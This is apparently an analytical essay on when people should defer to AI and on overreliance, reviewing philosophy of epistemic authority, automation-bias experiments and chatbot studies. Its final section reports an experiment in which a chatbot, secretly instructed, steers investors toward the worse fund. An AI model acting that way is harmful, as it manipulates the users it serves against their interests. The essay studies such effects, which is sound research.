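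Whether such exceptions help depends on how often a person's doubts are right. Suppose an authority answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right, and a layperson overrules it on four. If it was wrong on three of the four, she scores 97. If it was wrong on only one, she scores 93, which is worse than if she had accepted every answer. Raz avoids this issue by assuming that she has no other relevant information. Once she has some, his argument depends on how well she can tell the authority's mistakes from its correct answers, which is an empirical matter that experiments can measure.

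Defenders of replacement have tried to give laypeople some protection without requiring them to second-guess experts on their own subject. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* (2021) considers experts who predict that it will rain millstones tomorrow. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Grundmann argues that anyone can reject an authority on general grounds, for example because other authorities disagree, the argument contains a logical mistake, or the claim implies something false in another field. Jäger answers that all these warning signs may be missing in a badly misinformed community.

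### Keeping a loose watch

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that people have a set of mental abilities, which they called epistemic vigilance, that protect them from being misled. They reasoned that people benefit enormously from what others tell them, but that speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners were misled too often, they would stop listening, and communication would not have lasted, so they must have some way of filtering what they hear. Sperber and colleagues distinguished vigilance towards the source, which concerns whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, from vigilance towards the content, which concerns whether the message fits what the listener already believes.

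On their account, vigilance is compatible with trust. People on a crowded pavement trust one another not to collide, but they keep a loose watch for anyone who isn't looking where he is going. Similarly, a listener can accept most of what she hears with little effort and look harder when something seems wrong. Accepting claims unchecked is reasonable only while she can still notice signs of a problem.

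The usual ways of judging whether to trust someone may not work with a language model. In a person, fluent explanation and correct terminology are some evidence of competence, because they are hard to produce without having learned the subject. A language model can produce them as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that helps people notice when a human expert has gone beyond their expertise. Users therefore have little basis for judging the source, and judging the content helps only if they already know something about the subject.

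Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. They contrast chatbots with search engines, which return a list of documents for the user to judge. They also claim that language models track patterns in text and don't track truth at all. This claim is hard to reconcile with how often current systems are right, including on previously unsolved problems. But the warning about fluency doesn't depend on it. Even if a system is right 99% of the time, a vigilant user will miss its errors if they look as good as its correct answers.

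### Artificial authorities

A language model might not be the kind of thing that can be an authority. According to Marinov, the philosopher Rico Hauswald holds that a model cannot be a witness in the ordinary sense, because a witness believes what she says and knowingly tells it to someone. Hauswald still thinks a model can play a similar role for people who have much less information about a subject than it does. Their trust then has to rest on reliable signs that the model is accurate on that subject. Zagzebski's theory has room for this because she allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

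Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. According to Marinov, they think expertise requires understanding as well as correct answers. This objection has little force for a person who only wants to know the share of private renters, since she can reasonably accept a thermometer's reading without supposing that it understands heat. Hauswald's condition is harder for her to meet, because she needs evidence that the system is reliable on her kind of question.

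Lange considers applying Zagzebski's view to AI, so that a reliable system's output would replace the user's own reasons, and rejects it. He worries that a system's good record will lead users to assume that its outputs already account for their reasons. He proposes that a user defer to a system with a proven advantage unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a conflicting answer, or the user has a reason of her own that the output plausibly doesn't account for. For example, an officer might know that her city's boundaries changed last year.

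Lange suggests that the user can give the system her reason and ask again, though a model that tends to agree with its user might then change a correct answer. He calls his proposal a total evidence view because the user is supposed to add the output to her other reasons, not replace them with it. When none of the four conditions applies, though, she simply defers, so in most cases she would do what Zagzebski recommends. The proposal adds the four conditions for her to watch for. Lange concedes that few current systems would qualify for deference by default, but says that narrow medical imaging tools come close.

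Lange's third condition raises what Hauswald calls the user/2-AI problem, in which two apparently reliable systems give different answers and the user doesn't know enough to choose between them. Lackey recommends judging human experts partly by how well they explain themselves and respond to questions, but two language models may both do this well even when one of them is wrong. According to Marinov, Hauswald answers that the user has to look further into the reliability of both systems.

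A disagreement between two systems is still useful because the user learns which question to check. Suppose each system is right 95% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently and almost never give the same wrong answer. They are then almost certainly right when they agree, but each is right slightly less than half the time when they disagree. Marinov warns, however, that different models may repeat the same errors because their training data overlap. If the two systems share three of every five mistakes, their agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 95% to about 97%.

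### What deferring leaves out

A person can be right to accept an answer and still lack the understanding she needs. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his child that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand it, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Jäger describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, which usually involves weighing reasons for and against a view. A good teacher therefore wants pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, rather than drop them and adopt hers.

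Lackey gives a case in which being unable to explain an answer matters to somebody else. Matilda, an oncologist, has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know this, but thinks she is not in a position to give the patient the diagnosis as his expert, because she can't answer questions about how her colleague reached it. An officer who pastes in a chatbot's argument for a rent cap has the same difficulty when a councillor questions her.

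Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* that users can mistake a well-structured answer for their own understanding. For example, someone may have an AI-written program that runs but not know how to maintain it. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often this happens.

### When a check is worth its cost

For many everyday outputs, the choice between checking and accepting is a matter of cost. Let r be the system's reliability on this kind of question, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

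(1 − r) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Suppose the officer's checks catch 80% of errors, each check takes £20 of her time, and an error in a report costs £1,000.

| Reliability | Average loss a check prevents | Worth checking? | Errors that get through | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £40 | Yes | 1.0% | £30 |
| 97% | £24 | Yes | 0.6% | £26 |
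| 98% | £16 | No | 2.0% | £20 |
| 99% | £8 | No | 1.0% | £10 |

At 95% reliability, a person who uses the system's outputs in her reports should check them, and 1% of the outputs she uses will still contain an error she missed. At 99%, she should stop checking, and 1% will again contain an error. The more reliable system saves her time but doesn't reduce the errors in her reports.

Checking is no longer worthwhile once the system's accuracy reaches 97.5%, so when accuracy improves from 97% to 98%, the officer stops checking and the number of errors that get through more than triples. She is still right to stop, because the effort she saves outweighs the harm from the extra errors. But someone who saw only her reports might conclude that the system had deteriorated or that she had become careless. A rise in uncaught errors after people get a better tool therefore doesn't by itself show that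 they rely on it unreasonably.

### Where the rule breaks down

The officer has to know how reliable the system is on the kind of question she is asking, because its average reliability can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten of her questions are about national figures, on which the system is 99% reliable, and the rest are about her own city, on which it is 89% reliable. Checking a local figure prevents £88 of losses on average, and checking only the local figures reduces her cost per output from £20 to £13.20. She would miss this saving if she relied on the system's average reliability of 98%, which suggests never checking. She can also choose to check questions on which two systems disagree. If each then has about a 50% chance of being right, a check is worth about £400.

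Finding out how reliable the system is also takes a lot of checking. Since her checks miss a fifth of errors, the officer would need about 150 in a row with no error found before she could be 95% confident that the system was above the 97.5% threshold. She would need a separate run of checks for local and national figures, and perhaps new runs after the developer updated the model. Few chatbot users have a record like this, so they may be guessing at the reliability figure the calculation depends on.

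The rule also treats each error as separate. If the officer is about to copy one figure into 30 reports, an error would cost £30,000, and the check that was worth £8 at 99% reliability is worth £240. If she asks a second model to check the first, it may catch only 30% of the errors because the two models make many of the same ones. At 95% reliability, this check prevents £15 of losses and isn't worth £20. Under the rule, she should then accept the output, but the rule leaves out the option of not using the system, which may be better when nobody can check its work well.

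A person who checks outputs can do harm by rejecting correct ones. The officer who judged 100 yes-or-no answers caught 80% of the wrong ones, the rate assumed here, but she also rejected so many correct ones that she scored no better than the colleague who accepted everything. When a false alarm does serious harm, that harm has to be subtracted from the left side of the rule.

The person who decides whether to check must also bear the loss. If the officer would bear only £100 of the £1,000 loss and tenants the rest, then at 95% reliability a check saves her £4 on average and costs her £20. She therefore has a reason to skip a check that the tenants have reason to want. A council can correct this by requiring the check or giving her paid time for it.

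Finally, the rule counts only the errors that a check prevents. A person may also learn by doing the work. Rismanchian and colleagues, for example, estimate that college students' odds of answering some retention questions correctly fell by 25% after ChatGPT's release. Doing the work may also prepare a person to answer for the result, and Matilda lacked that preparation. At 99% reliability, such benefits would have to be worth more than £12 per check to change the decision. Technology can also change the decision by making checks cheap and thorough, as software that verifies mathematical proofs does.

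### How much judgment could add

Applying the checking rule requires an estimate of how much a person could gain by judging outputs one at a time. Guo and colleagues provide a way to measure this in an experiment. Their baseline is the score of the better of two blind policies, always following the system or always keeping one's own answer. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and uses that information perfectly. The difference is the most that judging case by case could add.

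They express two losses as shares of this difference: reliance loss, the points a person loses by accepting too many or too few outputs, and discrimination loss, the points lost by accepting the wrong ones. For the officer, the baseline is 80, and the benchmark is 100 if the information in front of her was enough to identify every wrong output. The difference is then 20 points, so her 12 points of reliance loss are 60% of what judging could have added, and her 8 points of discrimination loss are 40%.

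But if nothing in front of her distinguished the right outputs from the wrong ones, the ideal decision-maker would accept all 100 and score 80, and judging case by case could not improve on that. Accepting the 20 wrong outputs is a failure under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, but under Guo and colleagues' standard it is the best anyone could do with that information. Opening the census table would give her more information and so raise the benchmark, but the measure does not account for the time this would take.

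Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The system was so much better at this than the participants that always following it beat almost every group. Even an ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than always following the system, so accepting its verdicts unchecked would have been reasonable.

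In another study, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with a system about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than the people or the system alone but remained far below the benchmark. That benchmark is probably too high because Guo and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they were scoring, though they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version. Participants did accept too many outputs, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all the loss came from misjudging which outputs to accept. Persuading them to trust the system less would therefore hardly have helped.

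## Experiments with automated aids that give a verdict

Some automated aids give a verdict, such as an alarm, a classification or an estimate, without arguing for it. Programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans are one example. Experiments with such aids are easy to score, because the experimenter knows whether each verdict was right and can see whether the person followed it. Many of the terms for overreliance, including "automation bias", come from such experiments on aircraft cockpits.

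### The job left to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it fails, which people do badly. Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

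Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operators, and then asks the operators to check that it is working. The operators can't repeat its calculations in time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor check on it.

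This second argument applies when checking a decision means making it again. It is weaker when the operator can check the verdict against something simple and reliable, such as a gauge next to the alarm. Bainbridge's worry about attention would still apply in that situation, which psychologists tested in the 1990s.

### Eighty students and a simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

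Half the students had only the map and gauges. The other half also had an aid that displayed messages about these events and recommended a response. Over eight flights, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It displayed no message for six events, and for another six it recommended a response that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate.

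The experiment measured both forms of automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid fails to report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or in spite of other information. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time. Of the 39 students in this analysis, one never followed the wrong advice and nine followed it all six times.

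*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives average scores that show how the aid affected overall performance. The last figure in the third row below comes from subtracting the other scores from the total.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

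In the 1999 study, the group with the aid did better over all 100 events than the group without it. The paper's abstract says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Overall, the aid added about 11 correct responses and took away about 6. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20 events in 100. These counts weight all events equally, although missing an engine fire would be more serious than missing most other events.

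The students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when by Skitka's count it was 94%, so overestimating it doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Students who thought the aid often gave wrong advice made fewer errors, but this may only mean that people who caught its mistakes had more of them to remember.

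### Crews and professional pilots

Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, to test whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Telling people that they must verify the aid's advice made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of 6 under the usual training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

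Professional pilots, who might be more careful than students with little at stake on a desktop simulator, have also acted on a false automated warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

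These pilots knew what a proper test of the message would be, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain what they did. But the study had no comparison group without the message system, and pilots who believe an engine is burning have a reason to act fast that the students didn't have.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also studied airline pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. When pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. Someone may therefore sincerely report having checked an output when they had not.

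### Attention as the common cause

Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed both sets of studies and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, people look less often at whatever the machine monitors, so they miss events it fails to report and evidence that its advice is wrong.

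Skitka's flight task fits this description, since the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges only an occasional glance. The tracking results fit less well. If the aid had let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the other group, but their tracking was not significantly better. Perhaps they did not put the attention they saved to good use.

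A person can also look at the right gauge and still follow the aid, either because she doesn't take in the reading or because she takes it in and believes the aid anyway. Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down numbers without noticing them, failed to take in the reading. In both cases, an observer would record that the person had checked the gauge.

The right remedy depends on why people make errors with the aid. Making a gauge easier to see may help people who never look at it, but it won't do much for those who read it correctly and trust the aid more. Researchers can't tell these two groups apart from an error count alone.

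### How far an estimate moves people

People can only obey or ignore an alarm, but they can move part of the way toward an estimate. The formula for weight of advice, the share of that distance they cover, is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first guesses that 31% of households rent privately, then settles on 25% after seeing the system's estimate of 23%, her weight of advice is (25 − 31) / (23 − 31), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. If her first guess had also been 23%, the formula would divide by zero, leaving the weight undefined. Averages of this measure can be misleading, because a group in which everyone goes halfway has the same average as one in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it.

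The best weight to give the system's estimate depends on how accurate each party is. Suppose the officer's guesses are typically off by 12 points and the system's by 4, with independent, unbiased errors. The weight that minimizes her average squared error is 12² / (12² + 4²), or 0.9, which brings her typical error down to 3.8 points. If she splits the difference, her typical error is 6.3 points, which is worse than if she had simply adopted the system's number. A person can therefore move a long way toward a system's estimate and still rely on it too little. The main finding of *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that people may do roughly what she does when she splits the difference.

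### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite. Across several experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and predicting how popular songs would be.

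Differences in the alternative to the algorithm explain much of the conflict. In the main experiments on appreciation, the alternative was another person's advice. When Logg and colleagues instead had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People may well prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's, and their own to both. Dietvorst's participants had also just seen the algorithm fail, which gave them a specific reason to distrust it.

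Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This is underreliance by the people who might seem best able to judge the advice.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This seems hard to apply to estimating a quantity from a picture, where nobody is deciding on anyone's behalf. There may also be no general attitude toward algorithms to explain. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about evenly. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted toward it, but many others kept their original preference.

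Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation don't measure how well people tell good advice from bad. An experiment that changes only the label on a piece of advice shows how readily people accept it from each source.

### Real and synthetic faces

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, varied both the stated source of advice and whether it was correct. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked which were which. Each face appeared beside a card with a prediction. Some participants read that the predictions came from AI, and others read that they came from people. The researchers had made up all the predictions and made exactly half of them wrong.

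On average, participants agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions when they thought AI had made them and 46.9 when they thought people had, which was not a significant difference. Overall, they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues concluded that participants used the predictions strategically, relying on them more when they were useful.

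That conclusion does not account for how often people would have agreed with the cards by coincidence. Pearson and colleagues' baseline was an earlier study in which people judged such faces without guidance and were right 67% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who never read the cards would, on average, match 26.8 of the right predictions and 13.2 of the wrong ones.

| | Agreed with right predictions (of 40) | Agreed with wrong predictions (of 40) | Difference |
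|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the cards, by calculation | 26.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| All participants | 30.3 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Said they always used the guidance | 29.6 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| Said they sometimes used it | 30.8 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Said they did not use it | 29.6 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

Compared with this imaginary person, participants agreed with about three and a half more right predictions and about four more wrong ones. The cards influenced them almost equally in both cases, so the guidance left their overall accuracy at 66%. Participants could reject a wrong prediction when they could see for themselves what kind of face it was, but there is little sign that they could recognise wrong predictions in any other way.

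Pearson and colleagues also report a score of 0.90 on d′ (d-prime), a standard measure of discrimination on which zero means none. Because of how they counted the answers, the score measures how well people separated right guidance from wrong, though they interpret it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. The imaginary person who never read the cards would score 0.88 on the same measure.

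Among people with AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI scored lower on this measure. The researchers did not find this pattern among people who thought the guidance was human. These results fit the idea that liking AI makes people check it less, but a direct comparison of the two groups would be stronger evidence than a significant pattern in only one of them.

If participants had answered before seeing the prediction, as in other researchers' face-matching studies, the results would have shown how each card changed their answers. The guidance was also no more accurate than chance, and participants received £5 however well they did. People who use a system that is right 95% of the time have more reason to follow it and get less practice at spotting its errors.

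### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) collected participants' answers both before and after a robot gave its opinion. They told participants that the task simulated drone warfare and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, the robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not learn during the task which answers had been right.

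In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and kept it 98.8% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed their answer after 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. People were somewhat less likely to change their first answer if it was right, but accuracy after disagreement in the second experiment was still below chance.

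The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, people changed their answers after 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and after 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and judging by the outcome it was overreliance, but it is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. They had rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. They also couldn't check their answers because the symbol had disappeared, whereas in Skitka's experiment the gauges stayed on the screen the whole time.

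A very alert participant might have noticed that the robot disagreed with her half the time, but 12 rounds were too few to conclude from this that either of them was guessing. If two parties make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and disagree on half of them in the long run, at least one must be guessing. Over 12 rounds, however, even a robot that was right 90% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing with a typical participant from the first experiment in six or more rounds. A participant who correctly concluded that one of them was guessing could also have decided that it was her.

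When the robot disagreed was determined at random, so its verdict must have caused the difference between people keeping 98.8% of their answers and keeping 41.7%. Harder images or less careful people could not explain it. Records of ordinary use can rarely separate the effect of a verdict from these other causes.

The robot said things like "I don't agree" without giving reasons, so comparing it with a text box doesn't show what happens when a machine does give them. A chatbot, unlike the robot, would have produced an explanation if a participant had asked why. Explanations might expose a system's mistakes or make them more convincing, and we can't learn which from an experiment with bare verdicts. Such an experiment also reveals little about someone who asks a system to write a whole housing report, because she has no first answer to defend and may not notice how many separate claims she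 is accepting.

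## Experiments with language models that answer questions

Chatbots are harder to study than alarms because they give reasons with their answers, even wrong ones, and because people choose whether to ask them. Current systems also make few mistakes on short questions with clear answers, so researchers who want to study how people handle mistakes usually have to insert them deliberately or look for questions that a model gets wrong.

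### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave preregistered three experiments, filing their predictions and methods in advance. The 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

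Participants with access to AI saw a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Either way, it added a short explanation. Participants then typed their own answer.

In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had access to it, and they solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the puzzles, nearly half of the total, on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult the chatbot, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Access raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who got more wrong answers from the chatbot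 were not significantly less confident.

Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed its answer in 79.8% of those cases, so they followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798). Their accuracy was 14.3 points lower than that of people who had no chatbot. On net, about a third of the wrong answers they followed (14.3 out of 42.1) replaced a right one.

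| Of every 100 puzzles in Study 1 | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants consulted it | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| Participants consulted it and gave its answer | 50.4 | 42.1 |
| Change in puzzles solved, compared with no chatbot | +25.2 | −14.3 |
| Change for each answer followed | +0.50 | −0.34 |

In most of the other cases, people would probably have been wrong anyway, because the planted errors were ones people tend to make unaided. An error that few people make on their own might be easier to notice, but those who followed it would more often have been right without help.

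The harm is larger as a share of the people who could have solved the puzzle alone. If those who consulted the chatbot were as good at puzzles as the comparison group, about 46 in every 100 would have found the answer without it. The wrong advice kept about 27 (14.3 / 52.8) of those 46 from finding it, or nearly three in five.

### Deadlines, pay and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed puzzle. On that puzzle, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the deadline, people who used the chatbot at least twice still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

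People followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the deadline and 74.6% without it, so the deadline did not clearly make them more credulous. When the researchers pooled all three studies, they found more cognitive surrender under time pressure. But their measure compares following a wrong answer with overriding it correctly, and rushed people who rejected a wrong answer often had no time to find the right one.

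Study 3 tested whether pay and feedback would help people judge a chatbot's answers. About half of 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more skeptical. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

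Pay and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles attempted without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell to 45.5% in the paid group and 30.7% in the unpaid group, drops of 18.7 and 11.7 points. The paid group may have dropped further because it had more right answers to lose, but the difference could also be chance, since each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot.

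Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. People who reported more trust in AI followed more wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer, though in Study 2 alone, only trust predicted how often people followed wrong answers. People completed the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their responses may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

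### Giving up on "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro mainly studied whether people would rather decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In most of the experiments, those in the AI groups could also request an answer from a model called Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

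In one experiment, every AI answer was a mistake that the researchers had recorded earlier. Access to AI cut how often people declined to answer from 44% to 3%. Across all groups with no money at stake, it also cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

The drop in accuracy matters as much as the drop in "I don't know" answers. In Study 3, participants without AI and without money at stake declined to answer 32% of the time, were right 28% of the time, and were wrong about 40% of the time. With AI, they declined 2% of the time, were right 11%, and were wrong about 87%. Of this 47-point increase in wrong answers, roughly 30 points came from people who would otherwise have declined and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. In Study 2, which also measured confidence, AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

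The researchers chose questions that the AI answered wrongly to rule out a harmless explanation for the fall in "I don't know" answers. If the AI had been right, people would have done well to give its answer instead of admitting ignorance. Because it was wrong, they argue, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the fall.

But participants didn't know that the advice was bad. If their usual chatbot answered film questions correctly, they had as much reason to accept a wrong answer from this one as a right one. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the six questions in July 2026, all three got the hardest one, about a character's car, wrong, but they were often right on the others. The experiment shows that access to wrong answers harmed people, but not whether they were unreasonable to accept them.

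Financial incentives changed behavior somewhat. In Study 2, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. When AI was available, participants with this incentive requested its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without the incentive, and were right 17% of the time, compared with 10%. They still declined only 2% of the time. A person with that group's average scores would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for someone without AI and nothing for someone who declined every time.

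When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, still far below the 41% among people without it. Money increased "I don't know" answers by similar amounts in both groups, although the researchers had predicted a smaller increase when AI was available. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as summaries now do in search engines. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

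### Advice to buy the worse fund

A company could also set up a chatbot to steer its customers. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a choice between two investment funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Participants first decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, knowing that the final value would determine their real pay. They then chose a fund. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

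An investor who puts in 45 units keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with Fund A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with Fund B. Any change in the index multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so Fund A always pays her more. An investor who puts in all 100 units always gets more from Fund B. One fund was therefore strictly worse for each investor, and she could have identified it with two multiplications.

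Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others could talk to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had hidden instructions to promote a randomly chosen fund. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. They also recruited lay people and self-described financial professionals as advisors, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

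| Who advised | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot moved people further in both directions than lay advisors did. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference.

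The advice changed how readily people chose the promoted fund much more than how well they told good recommendations from bad ones. People with advice chose the promoted fund 87.2% of the time when it was better and 65.6% when it was worse. This gives a d′, the measure of discrimination used in the experiment with real and synthetic faces, of about 0.73. People without advice would have scored about 0.70 if the researchers had labelled one fund at random as promoted and hidden the label from them.

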